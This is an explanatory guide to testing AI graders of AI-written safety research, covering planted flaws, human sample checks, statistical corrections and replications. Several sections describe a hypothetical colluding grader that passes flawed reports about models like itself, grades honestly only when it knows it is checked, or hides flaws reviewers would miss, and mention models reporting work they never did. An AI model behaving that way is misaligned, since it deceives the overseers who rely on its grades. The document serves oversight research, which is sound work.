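The instructions can matter as much as the model. Zubeldia and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7 as an agent with the same tools and two different prompts. It found 28.8% of the astrophysics errors with a one-sentence request for a referee report and 61.0% with detailed instructions. It never downloaded the papers that each study cited, though it could have, and even with the detailed instructions it caught only 26.7% of the citation errors. A system that had to download the cited papers caught 46.7%. A lab should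 therefore test its grader with the same prompt and tools that it uses for real work.

Some kinds of error are much harder to find than others. Together, the systems in Litvak's test found 93 of the 100 errors, and all seven they missed were omissions. In one case, Litvak had deleted a paper's statement that it reported every measure and exclusion, and no reviewer asked whether the authors had left any out. This is worrying for safety research, where a report could mislead by leaving out the runs in which a model misbehaved.

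### False alarms, and flaws that never reach the grade

Those 93 came from pooling, where a flaw counts as found if any one system mentions it. Pooling finds more flaws than a majority vote does, but it also collects every system's false alarms. GPT-5.5 alone made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers, and nobody checked how many of the comments that didn't match a known flaw were right. Users of a public reviewing website run by Nguyen and colleagues disliked 283 comments, and an AI judge classed 109 of those as false alarms. But users voted on only 2.5% of all comments, so these figures are weak evidence of the overall false alarm rate.

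Zubeldia and colleagues measured false alarms by running the reviewers on unaltered papers. Their own system, Skepthical, reported 106 problems in the 15 astrophysics papers. AI judges, with some automatic checks, found only 2.8% of these clearly false; the rest were either real problems or open to argument. Since even supposedly clean papers averaged about seven reported problems each, a lab that failed every report in which a reviewer found a problem would fail nearly all of them.

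A reviewer can also notice a flaw and leave it out of the review. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes a reviewing system that keeps a log as it investigates a paper. On 115 papers with one inserted error each, it mentioned the error in 27% of its reviews, more than any system it was compared with. Some of the errors missing from its final reviews were in its logs. There is no sign that it omitted them deliberately, and a review has to leave some things out. But a flaw's absence from a review doesn't prove that the reviewer missed it.

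AI reviewers sometimes describe evidence they have never seen. Half of the reviews that Alharbi's two models wrote from text alone described figures the models had not been given. A lab can easily test for this by removing a figure and checking whether the review still discusses it.

### Ask which experiment worked

Inserted flaws test whether a grader can find mistakes, but not whether it can judge which ideas will work. Experiments that finished after its training can test that judgment.

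*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,585 pairs of competing methods from AI papers. Both methods in a pair came from the same paper's results, which made the comparison fairer, and the winner was the method that did better on more of the benchmarks. At least one method in each pair appeared after June 1, 2024, when the training data for GPT-4.1, the main model, ended. The model received descriptions with the results removed and could search only for papers from before that date.

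After training on 6,000 older pairs, GPT-4.1 picked the winner 77% of the time. Without that training it scored 51.9%, which Wen and colleagues call no better than guessing. That may be too harsh, because they asked about each pair in both orders and counted it as wrong if the model changed its choice. A model that guessed at random each time would score only 25%, although one that guessed once per pair and kept its guess would score 50%. A lab that uses this test should separately report how often the grader changes its choice and how often its consistent choices are right.

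Wen and colleagues also tested whether the trained model relied on superficial features. Adding the names of famous labs to the losing ideas made little difference. They then had an AI model suggest hundreds of other features that might influence the trained model, such as how specialised an idea was. On average, the trained model's accuracy was 81.3% when such a feature favoured the winning idea and 68.5% when it favoured the losing one. So the model did use these features to some extent, but it still usually picked the winner when they favoured the loser.

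On 45 pairs from language research, the trained system got 29 right (64.4%), while the majority verdict of five specialists got 22 (48.9%). Forty-five pairs are too few to measure the system's lead precisely. Bansal and colleagues found that newer models do well at a related task, predicting whether a change to a program will help or hurt. Such tests are also getting easier to build. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), for example, takes its pairs from public leaderboards.

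A model can forecast results well without being a good grader, though. It could correctly predict that one training method will beat another, because it usually does, and still miss a mistake in the report that compares them. The test is most relevant when the grader will be used to choose which proposals to fund or run.

### Use research that nobody published

Even a recent paper may have leaked into a model's training data through an early draft or a talk. Research that has never been shared is safer. A lab can collect finished studies of this kind, including ones that failed, remove the results, and ask the grader for the probability that each idea worked. The Brier score measures how accurate these forecasts were. The lab should first search for public traces of each study and make sure the descriptions of failed studies are as long and polished as those of successful ones.

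Wen and colleagues did a small version of this with 33 pairs, each comparing an unpublished idea with a standard method. Their system picked the winner in 21 of them, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that the system can judge new ideas. A bigger test would take a lot of work, because researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea.

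Labs can also use their own abandoned drafts, which are easier to get. If a lab found a serious error in a report before publishing it, the draft contains a flaw that nobody planted and that isn't in any model's training data. The lab can give the grader both the draft and the corrected version.

### Greenblatt's tests for work that is hard to check

Graders are harder to test on conceptual research because it often has no result to hide from them. Ryan Greenblatt discusses this problem in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, which is about how people could come to trust AI systems with nearly all safety research and the strategic decisions around it. His proposals are for such systems in general but would also work for graders.

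The first way is to use another field as a stand-in. People have worked on string theory for decades, for example, so they can judge work in it better than work in a new field. Developers could train a model on data that leaves out the field's later findings, or only on data from before a certain date, and see whether it makes sensible progress from there. To test a grader this way, they could give it early proposals from the field and compare its grades with what specialists now think of those proposals. Greenblatt expects stand-in fields to allow the most thorough tests but to be a lot of trouble to set up. He also thinks they would be less useful for testing strategic decisions.

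Another proposal, from Greenblatt, is to test whether models can reproduce or improve on unpublished findings from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), two organisations that study risks from advanced AI. Some of this work may resemble the hardest research that people would want AI to do. But nobody has an independent answer key for it, so whether a model agrees with MIRI doesn't establish whether the model is right. The material would also lose its value if it got into later training data.

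Greenblatt also suggests studying how well good behaviour carries over from work that people can check to work they can't. Developers would train models with weaker oversight than they could provide, then use the better oversight to see how much worse the models did. For a grader, that could mean training it on students' verdicts and testing it against specialists'. If its grades got much worse as the training verdicts got worse, that would be a reason to distrust it on research that even specialists judge badly.

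Greenblatt mostly assumes that people have dealt with scheming separately, and warns that his tests are unlikely to withstand deliberate manipulation. A scheming model could appear trustworthy by doing well on the string theory and still do badly on the safety research.

### Planted flaws and natural ones

The detection rates above are for planted errors. Litvak planted roughly equal numbers of each type, but nobody knows how common each type is in real papers. Suppose a grader catches 90% of numerical errors and 20% of omissions. It would catch 55% of the errors in a test with equal numbers of each. If four-fifths of the serious errors in real reports were omissions and the rest were numerical, it would catch only 34% of them.

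Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones. Nguyen and colleagues warn that when AI models write and check the errors, the errors may tend to be the kinds that AI models notice. An edit also tends to contradict something elsewhere in the paper, so a reader can catch it by comparing passages. This may not work for a natural flaw such as measuring the wrong thing, because the paper's method, results and conclusions may all agree.

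But planted flaws aren't always easier to find than natural ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55% of the natural proof errors in SPOT. With detailed instructions from Zubeldia and colleagues, it found 45% of the mathematical errors they had inserted in astrophysics papers and 62% of those in machine learning papers. The tests differ in too many ways for a close comparison, and some of the inserted errors were deliberately subtle. Xi and colleagues removed the errors that were easy to find, so their 39% may be too pessimistic.

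Collections of natural errors are also biased, because they include only errors that somebody has found. A grader that catches 90% of them could still miss most of the errors that nobody has found. Using both kinds of error helps, but neither gives the false pass rate on real reports.

### When the grader recognises a test

Planted work can be easy to recognise. Litvak put ten errors in each paper, and Zubeldia and colleagues put four in each altered copy. Both numbers may be higher than the number of serious errors a grader usually sees in one report. Asking the grader to find the error also reveals the test. If the lab wants to keep the check secret, it is better to plant one flaw per report and use the usual grading request, although the lab then needs more reports.

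This test needs quite a lot of planted flaws. A grader that catches all 30 could still miss nearly 10% of flaws of the same kind, because a grader with that miss rate would catch all 30 about once in 20 tries. The lab also has to keep a private list of the reports with planted flaws and withdraw them after grading, so that nobody acts on a false result.

Greenblatt suggests another way to find out whether recognition matters: mislead the model about the test and see whether its behaviour changes. At the extreme, this could mean building a fake world around the model. A lab could start smaller by telling the grader in some sessions that its grade will decide whether a safeguard stays in place, and in others that the grade is for practice. If the grader catches a flaw in the practice sessions but lets the same flaw through when the grade seems to count, something besides the research is affecting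 its grades.

For the same reason, a pass is weak evidence that the grader is willing to report flaws when it matters. A colluding grader would lose nothing by catching errors in string theory, or in ordinary reports that don't affect it.

A failure can be more informative if the grader has already shown that it can do the task. Suppose it catches 90% of a certain kind of flaw in ordinary reports. The lab then puts the same kind of flaw into ten sensitive reports about models like the grader, and the grader misses five. An honest grader with the same ability would miss five or more in only about one of every 600 such ten-report tests, if the flaws are equally hard to find and its mistakes are independent.

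To make the flaws equally hard to find, the lab can write its reports in pairs that share the same experiment, numbers and flaw. One report would be about models like the grader and the other about unrelated software. If specialists find the flaw equally often in both but the grader finds it only in the software reports, lack of skill probably isn't the reason. The lab should also repeat the test with more detailed instructions, since better instructions more than doubled one agent's detection rate in a study by Zubeldia and colleagues. If the gap remains, the grader may be colluding, or its training may have unintentionally made it prefer reports that are favourable to AI.

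## Have people check a sample

Planted flaws test a grader only on faults that someone thought to plant. To learn how often the grader misgrades real reports, a lab can have people check some of them. If the lab picks those reports at random, it can also use the results to estimate how often the grader misgrades the rest.

### What people can check

People often can't judge AI-written research from a quick read. Experts could instead spend weeks on each of a few reports, rerunning the analysis and reading the papers it relies on. Or reviewers could examine parts of many reports, for example by checking whether the code does what the text describes.

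Ordinary peer review is less thorough than either. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on academic publishing, describes an experiment in which researchers put nine major errors into each of three medical papers and sent them to over 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*. The reviewers found about three of the nine on average. According to *(Errors in statistical tests)3*, reviewers seldom have a study's data or code, and wouldn't realistically have time to check them if they did. Reviewers of the FARS papers had the code and logs, and they flagged integrity problems in more than a quarter of the papers.

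Checking parts of a report is useful because questions about the parts can be answered. *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research* first simulated auditors who could recognise false findings, but acknowledged that this would be hard, because studies that overturn a finding often go unpublished and nobody has had time to replicate recent findings. So it also simulated auditors who look for specific mistakes, such as outcome switching, where a paper reports different outcomes from those in the study's plan. An earlier project had found outcome switching in 58 of 67 recent trials in leading medical journals. A lab could check AI-written reports for the same fault by comparing each report's results with the plan and logs that the author model left.

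People can also check citations, but the results need a human baseline. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* pooled 27 studies and estimated that 11.9% of references in medical papers were seriously wrong about what the cited work said. By that estimate, an author model with a 10% error rate would be about as careful as medical researchers. But the rates in the individual studies ranged from 2% to 55%, so the lab should have the same reviewers apply the same rules to some human papers.

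Checks of this kind measure only the faults that checkers look for, so the lab should list beforehand which faults are serious enough to make a report flawed. The share of reports with at least one of those faults is then the minimum share that are flawed.

### Fix the grades before drawing the sample

The order of the steps matters:

1. The grader grades every report in the batch, and the lab stores the grades where nobody can change them.
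2. The lab draws the sample at random. If it drew the sample first, a colluding grader that found out which reports people would check could grade only those honestly.
3. At least two reviewers judge each sampled report separately, without seeing its grade.
4. The lab compares the human verdicts with the stored grades.

Hiding the AI's grades from reviewers prevents the grades from influencing them. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested this with 410 people who labelled texts, some of whom saw a model's suggested labels. Those who saw the suggestions often adopted them, and felt more confident but worked no faster. When the researchers used these people's labels to score the model, its score on some categories rose by as much as 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. A lab that asks experts to approve or reject an AI's grades would probably overestimate the grader in the same way.

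The sample doesn't have to treat all reports equally. A lab may want to check more of the passes, since it will act on those, and every pass on a sensitive report. It then has to count each verdict in proportion to the number of reports it represents. Take the honest grader from the running example, which passed 480 of 1,000 reports, 24 of them sensitive:

| Group | Reports | Checked | Found sound | Each counts as | Estimated sound |
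|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive passes | 24 | 24 | 18 | 1 | 18 |
| Other passes | 456 | 76 | 57 | 6 | 342 |
| Fails | 520 | 52 | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 152 | 79 | | 400 |

The reviewers found 79 of 152 reports sound, or 52%. That is too high for the whole batch, because reports the model passed are overrepresented in the sample. After reweighting, the estimate is 400 in 1,000, which is correct. However, reweighting also makes a mistake in a thinly sampled group change the estimate more. If a reviewer wrongly judges one of the 52 failed reports sound, the estimate rises by ten reports.

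Reweighting works only if the lab knows each report's chance of selection. If staff pick the reports that look interesting or short, nobody knows how many other reports each one represents.

### How far experts agree about safety research

A sample's usefulness depends on how reliable people's verdicts on it are, and experts often disagree about safety research. The best evidence of this disagreement comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a test of whether AI models can judge proposals for safety research. Because it covers proposals rather than finished reports, the experts were judging what would be worth doing.

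Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for Anthropic's fellowship programme. They had Claude Opus 4.6 work out what questions might have led to those proposals, and added some questions of their own. They kept 45 questions, and Opus 4.6 wrote three new proposals for each, 135 in all.

Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, then judged the proposals. Four of them worked on each question:

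1. Each researcher scored the three proposals from 1 to 5 and rated their own confidence as weak, medium or strong. They had 90 minutes for every five questions, or about six minutes per proposal.
2. The four split into two pairs, and each pair discussed its disagreements for an hour per five questions.
3. Each researcher revised their scores.

All this took about 90 hours of researchers' time. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, who hadn't taken part in the same discussion.

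Before discussion, researchers agreed with the other pair on 53% of comparisons, about what they would have got by tossing a coin. After discussion, when the researcher was strongly confident, the figure was 68%. It would be easy to credit the discussion for the rise, but Baig and colleagues also report agreement at every level of confidence:

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
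|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Overall agreement didn't rise after discussion. Agreement on strongly confident judgments rose from 59% to 68%, but there were only 76 such judgments before discussion and 65 after, so chance could explain the difference. Leaving out the judgments that researchers were less sure of clearly raised agreement, but this excluded about four in five judgments.

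The final test leaves out even more. It includes a pair of proposals only if the same researcher was strongly confident about both and scored them at least two points apart. No proposal appears in more than ten pairs. These rules left 92 pairs, drawn from 50 proposals.

Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree with the preferred answer on 77% of these pairs. In many pairs the two proposals answered different questions, and no single researcher from outside the discussion had scored both. So they took one outside researcher's score for each proposal and checked which was higher. Agreement was 83% when the same outside researcher had scored both proposals, but that was true of only 50 of the 92 pairs.

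The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the preferred answer on 60% of pairs, and no other model did clearly better than guessing. With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten points. The gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is probably real, but the ranking of the other models means little. Models released since August may do better.

Two weaknesses explain part of the gap. Swapping the order of the proposals changed the probability models gave their preferred one by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its total was 60%, which implies that it scored only about 25% on the 18 pairs that shared a question, much worse than guessing. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from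 the prompt, models improved on those pairs by 17 points.

The 77% and 60% figures apply to unusually clear cases. A lab that checks a random sample can't drop the reports its reviewers are unsure about, because the grader had to grade those too. If reviewers spend six minutes on each proposal and don't discuss it, their verdicts on such a sample could be nearly useless as a reference. Weeks of study should produce better verdicts, but TASTE didn't test that.

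### When more than one verdict is reasonable

Longer study would remove some disagreements but not others. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and sorted the reasons researchers had disagreed. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. More careful reading would fix many of these. But two careful experts could still have different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations (23% of cases), or give different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility (21%).

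Experts disagree a lot in other fields too. The Unjournal, an organisation that pays experts to evaluate working papers in economics and social science, asks them to rate each paper from 0 to 100 against other recent work. *Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026) gave 45 of these papers to GPT-5 Pro with the same guidelines. Two experts' rankings had a correlation of 0.43. GPT-5 Pro's rankings had a correlation of 0.52 with the experts' average, or 0.44 after adjusting for the lower noise in an average. The paper concludes that the model is comparable to one more expert.

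Whether GPT-5 Pro agrees with experts as well as they agree with each other depends on the measure. The ordinary correlation, which takes into account the distance between scores as well as their order, was 0.57 between two experts but only 0.34 between the model and their average. The model gave middling scores to papers that experts thought very good or very bad, and its scores were 6.4 points higher on average. So it might help a lab decide what to read first, but it would be a poor choice for spotting the worst papers. All these figures are rough. For example, the 95% interval for the experts' rank correlation runs from 0.13 to 0.66.

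Two paid experts' grades correlated at only 0.43. With agreement that low, a lab planning a sample would need to average the grades of about five reviewers per report for the reviewers' shared view to account for four-fifths of the variation in the average.

Averaging doesn't help if two verdicts are both defensible. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study what happens when reviewers must choose one answer but find more than one reasonable. Different people choose in different ways, and an AI judge may choose in yet another way. Judges are usually checked by how often they agree with the majority. This favors a judge that chooses among reasonable answers as people do, even if another judge is better at recognizing which answers are reasonable.

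Guerdan and colleagues tested five AI models as judges of online comments that people had rated as very toxic, toxic, or "not toxic or hard to say". The data didn't record which other answers the raters would have accepted, so the researchers tried several assumptions. When they assumed that up to 20% of the raters who chose "not toxic or hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic", the usual check picked the best judge. When they assumed 30%, it picked a judge that made the same decisions as people on 55% of comments, while another judge did so on 84%. The usual check can therefore fail badly, depending on which other answers the raters would have accepted.

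To fix this, the lab could ask reviewers to choose between "sound", "flawed" and "either verdict is reasonable". In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, adding the third option made one rating per item as useful for choosing an AI grader as three ratings without it. If reviewers then call 35 of 100 reports sound, 55 flawed and 10 arguable, the lab can report that between 35% and 45% are sound. It can also leave out the 10 arguable reports when it counts the grader's mistakes, as long as it says so.

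### Use the sample to correct the other grades

Once the lab has verdicts from people, it can correct the grader's pass rate. In the running example, the grader passes 48% of reports, but only 40% are sound. Two methods recover the 40% figure.

The older one, the Rogan–Gladen formula, dates from 1978 and comes from medicine, where it corrects the results of imperfect diagnostic tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to AI judges. The human verdicts show that the grader passes 20% of flawed reports and fails 10% of sound ones. If a share θ of all reports are sound, the pass rate should be 0.9θ + 0.2(1 − θ). Solving for θ gives

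θ = (pass rate − false pass rate) / (1 − false pass rate − false fail rate) = (0.48 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20 − 0.10) = 0.40

The newer method, prediction-powered inference, uses the grader's net error in a random sample instead of separate error rates. In a sample of 100 reports, people would find about 12 false passes and 4 false fails. The grader therefore passes about 8 more reports per 100 than it should, so subtracting 8 percentage points from its 48% pass rate gives a corrected rate of 40%.

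The sample itself also gives 40%, since about 40 of the 100 reports would be sound. The grades are useful because real samples are never perfectly typical. Suppose that by luck the sample contains 54 passes instead of 48, and 44 sound reports instead of 40. The lab knows that the grader passed only 48% of the whole batch, so it can tell that the sample is too favourable and adjust for it:

θ = share sound in sample + λ × (pass rate in batch − pass rate in sample)

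The original method sets λ to 1, which gives 44% − 6% = 38%. This overcorrects, because not every pass is a sound report. A refinement called PPI++ estimates the best λ from the data, here about 0.67, which gives 44% − 4% = 40%. If the grades were useless, λ would be close to 0 and the lab would rely on the human verdicts alone.

For the running example, the methods compare as follows, assuming random samples from a large number of reports:

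| Method | Margin of error with 100 checks | Checks needed for a margin of ±5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Human verdicts alone | ±9.6 points | 369 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±10.2 points | 414 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±7.7 points | 236 |
| PPI++ | ±7.0 points | 195 |

Using the grades with PPI++ cuts the number of human checks the lab needs by almost half, but using them with the Rogan–Gladen formula does slightly worse than ignoring them. This fits with earlier theory. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference is always more precise than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. The proof assumes that a report's chance of being in the sample doesn't depend on its quality or its grade.

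Lee and colleagues report that Rogan–Gladen needs only about 200 human verdicts to give an interval less than 10 points wide, which is the same precision as ±5. But the formula's estimate in their example is exactly zero, so they cut off the half of the interval that falls below zero. Most labs' batches will include some sound reports, so 200 verdicts will probably give them a wider interval.

The savings also disappear in very small samples. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites evidence that prediction-powered inference can then do worse than the human verdicts alone, and sets a minimum of 15 human verdicts. That minimum is low, since 15 checks would give a margin of about ±20 points in the running example.

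### Error rates from one batch may not fit the next

Rogan–Gladen has an advantage when the lab wants to reuse old verdicts. Suppose the next batch is better, with 60% of reports sound. If the grader's error rates stay the same, it will pass 62% of the batch. Rogan–Gladen gives (0.62 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 60%, which is right, while subtracting the old 8 points gives 54%.

Assuming that error rates stay the same is risky, though, especially if a different model wrote the new reports. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measures a judge by J, which is 1 minus the sum of its two error rates. J is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for a useless one, and 0.7 in the running example. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores using the judge's error rates on one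 model's answers, a biology comparison favoured the wrong model, and its interval excluded the true value.

A low J makes this worse because the formula divides by it. A one-point error in the pass rate changes the corrected figure by 1.4 points when J is 0.7 and by 11 points when J is 0.09. A lab should therefore check a sample from each author model and be suspicious of the corrected figure if J is low for any of them. PPI++ performed better in Fiedler's simulations because it used separate human verdicts for each model, but this requires more checking.

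### How many reports to check

The right number depends on whether the lab wants to estimate a common fault or find a rare one. To estimate a share p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, it needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

If a quarter of the reports that the grader passes are flawed, the lab could estimate that share to within 12 percentage points by having people check 50 of the passed reports. It would need 72 checks to get within 10 points and 288 to get within 5, because halving the margin of error takes four times as many checks.

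Rare faults need a different calculation. If a fault affects a share f of reports and a reviewer notices it with probability s, each check has a chance fs of finding a case. The chance that n checks find none is (1 − fs)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, that has to be at most 5%, so

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − fs)

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one case of a fault that affects 1% of reports, a lab needs to check 299 reports if reviewers never miss the fault and 598 if they miss it half the time. If they notice only 2.6 cases in nine, like the *BMJ* reviewers on the hardest of the three papers, it needs to check over 1,000. These figures assume a steady stream of reports. In a single batch of 1,000 with ten faulty reports and perfect reviewers, 258 checks would be enough, because each sound report the lab rules out makes the next one more likely to be faulty.

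Finding nothing in a small sample proves little. If 50 checks turn up no cases, nearly 6% of reports could still have the fault.

At two weeks per report, one expert would need about twelve years to do 299 checks. Labs can therefore realistically search for rare faults only where people can check quickly, such as whether the results in a report match the logs. For faults that take weeks to find, a lab can do perhaps a few dozen checks. Those can show whether a large share of its reports are flawed, but they will probably miss a fault that occurs in one report out of a hundred.

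### Spend the checks where collusion would matter

In the running example, a random sample would not distinguish the honest grader from the colluding one. Each grader passes 480 reports, 120 of them flawed, so a random sample of 50 passed reports would contain about 12 flawed ones for either grader. About three of those 12 would be sensitive reports under the colluding grader and about one under the honest grader, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both correction methods also estimate that 40% of reports are sound, whichever grader is used.

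For about the same effort, the lab could check every sensitive report that passed. The colluding grader passed 48 sensitive reports, of which 30 are flawed. The honest grader passed 24, of which 6 are flawed. If each sensitive report the colluding grader passed had a one-in-four chance of being flawed, the same as the rate among all its passes, the chance of finding 30 or more flawed reports in 48 would be less than one in a million.

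A high share of flawed passes could also mean that most of the sensitive reports were bad. To rule this out, the lab can also check the sensitive reports that failed, which brings the total to 50 checks for either grader. These checks give the false pass rate on sensitive reports but don't explain it.

Correcting the total can't replace these checks. Suppose the lab applied the overall error rates to the colluding grader's sensitive reports, 96% of which passed. The Rogan–Gladen correction would give an estimate that 109% of them were sound, which is impossible, so the lab would at least know something was wrong. But if a more careful colluding grader passed 80%, the estimate would be a believable 86%, even though only 40% of the reports are sound.

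### Faults that no reviewer can see

All these calculations treat the human verdict as correct. Suppose that, of the 400 reports that reviewers would call sound, 100 contain a fault that no reviewer can recognise. Perhaps those 100 reports all rely on a test for deception that, unknown to anyone, doesn't measure deception. Only 30% of the batch is then sound, but a sample of 100 would give an estimate of about 40%, and so would a check of all 1,000. A bigger sample would only make the lab more confident in the wrong figure. In the formula for rare faults, s is zero for a fault like this, so no number of checks is enough.

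Such faults can make a better grader look worse. If a grader detected the fault and failed all 100 reports, the lab would record 100 false fails and conclude that the grader rejects at least a quarter of sound research. If the lab then trained the grader to match its reviewers, the grader would learn to ignore the fault.

Labs can plant known kinds of flaw in the reports that reviewers check, measure how often reviewers miss them, and allow for that rate when choosing the sample size. But labs can't plant a kind of flaw that nobody has thought of. If a colluding grader could predict what reviewers would miss, it might pass a flawed sensitive report only when reviewers would miss the flaw. Reviewers would then clear the grader even if they checked every sensitive report.

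## Repeat a sample of the studies

Repeating a study may expose faults that no reviewer can see in the report. Suppose a report concludes that a training method makes models less deceptive, and the grader passes it. If another team trains new models with the same method and finds them no less deceptive, the conclusion is in doubt.

### Three ways to repeat a study

A team can repeat a study in three ways, and each tests a different part of the grade:

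| What the team does | What it tests | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reruns the original code on the original data | Whether the reported numbers are what the work produced | Bad luck, bad data, a bad method |
| Repeats the experiment afresh, with new data or newly trained models | Whether the finding was a fluke | A design that misleads every time |
| Tests the claim under changed conditions, such as a different analysis, model or dataset | Whether the conclusion is as general as the report makes it | Faults that all the chosen conditions share |

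The first is usually called reproduction and the second replication, although AI researchers often say "reproduce" when an agent rebuilds an experiment from scratch.

Rerunning studies is a good way to catch invented work. Carnegie Mellon researchers gave nine AI systems 15 open scientific problems, and about 114 of the 135 write-ups failed an integrity check, according to the Russian business outlet Inc. Россия. Most of those failed because the models reported things they hadn't done.

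The largest comparison of all three comes from SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. It sampled claims from 3,900 social science papers published between 2009 and 2018. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) gives these results:

| Test | Papers | Result |
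|---|---|---|
| Same data, same analysis | 143 | 54% matched precisely, 74% at least roughly |
| Same data, other reasonable analyses | 100 | 74% of analyses reached the original conclusion, 34% found nearly the same effect size |
| New data | 164 | 49% replicated |

SCORE also found that its measures of credibility were only weakly related to one another. So even if every study a grader passes gives the same results when its analysis is rerun, many of the findings could still fail to replicate.

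Missing files were a big obstacle, with data available for only 24% of 600 papers. Of the papers whose authors had shared both data and code, 91% reproduced at least roughly, compared with 38% of those where the team had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. A lab that runs its own author models can avoid most of this problem by making them save their code, data and logs.

### Settle the rules before repeating anything

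The lab should:

1. Draw studies at random from each grade level. If it repeated only highly graded studies, it couldn't tell whether a good success rate was due to the grader or to a good batch.
2. Write down, for each study, which claim to test and what result will count as success.
3. Give the replicators the method but not the grade. Someone who knows that a study got a top grade may try harder to rescue a failed first attempt. Where possible, the lab should withhold the reported result too.
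4. Record how closely each result matched, and which studies nobody could repeat.
5. Keep the replicators' own code and data, because replicators make mistakes too.

Step 2 matters because the result can depend on how success is defined. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner et al., 2026) applied 13 definitions of success to SCORE's replications and got success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. A lab that chose its definition after the replications could make the same grader look good or bad.

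*Critically Engaged Pragmatism* (Lee, 2026) gives an older example from psychology. In one large project, 36% of replications found a statistically significant effect in the original direction. But when the researchers combined the original and new data, 68% of the studies showed one. The first figure reflects how often a repeat succeeds by itself, while the second is closer to how much confidence all the evidence supports. A lab should pick the definition of successful replication that fits the decision it has to make.

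The replication also needs to be large enough to detect the true effect, which is often smaller than the reported one. According to Tyner and colleagues, the SCORE replications typically had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the original size. But the average correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. A study with a 99.6% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.25 has about a 44% chance of detecting one of 0.10, so some of the failed replications may have missed real effects that were smaller than reported.

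Partial results are worth recording. If a report finds that a method cuts deception by 20 points and the replicators find a cut of 9, the method probably works and the report exaggerated its effect, which a record of "failed" would hide. Studies that nobody could repeat need their own category. Leaving them out could make the grader look more accurate than it is if unrepeatable studies tend to be bad ones, so the lab can report the success rate twice, once without them and once counting them as failures.

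Step 5 is easy to neglect. Pielke's *The Coming Replication Revolution* describes an anonymous, AI-assisted audit that listed 147 serious problems in 138 papers by two economists. The auditors did not publish their code or data, which made the audit much harder for anyone else to check.

### What 40 replications can show

Suppose a lab repeats 20 highly graded studies and 20 poorly graded ones. Of the first group 15 replicate (75%), and of the second 8 do (40%). The difference is 35 percentage points, with a standard error of

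√(0.75 × 0.25 / 20 + 0.40 × 0.60 / 20) = 0.146

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about 6 to 64 points. The grades therefore seem to carry some information about replication, but the lab can't tell how much. Even that is not quite certain, because by an exact test, which suits small samples better, a gap this large would appear about 5% of the time if the grades were worthless.

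A replication rate is not the same as the share of claims that are true, because replications go wrong in both directions. Suppose true claims replicate 80% of the time and false ones 10%. The Rogan–Gladen formula can correct for this, as it did for an imperfect grader:

share of claims that are true = (share that replicates − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10)

This gives 93% for the highly graded studies and 43% for the poorly graded ones.

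Both estimates are rough. With only 20 studies, the replication rate for high grades could plausibly be as low as 53%, which would mean about 62% of those claims are true. The estimates also depend on the assumed replication rates of 80% and 10%. If true claims replicated only 70% of the time, the formula would put the share of true claims among the highly graded studies at 108%, which is impossible. A lab can test the 80% assumption by having the same replicators repeat a few well-established findings without telling them which ones they are.

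Repeating the poorly graded studies is worth the expense. Eight of them replicated, so the grader may be marking down a lot of sound work. A lab that repeated only the studies that passed would have missed this.

### How well people and machines predict replications

Because replications are expensive, researchers have tried to forecast their results instead. The accuracy of these forecasts shows how well people can judge whether a finding will replicate by reading about it, which is also what a grader has to do.

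People are moderately good at predicting whether a study will replicate. In a prediction market, participants trade shares that pay out if the study replicates, and the final price is the group's forecast. *Predicting replicability* (Twardy, 2021) reports that markets correctly predicted the outcomes of 73% of 103 replications from four projects. Expertise helps less than one might expect. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, 233 people without a psychology doctorate made predictions about 27 well-known findings. They were right 59% of the time, and 67% when they knew how strong the original evidence was.

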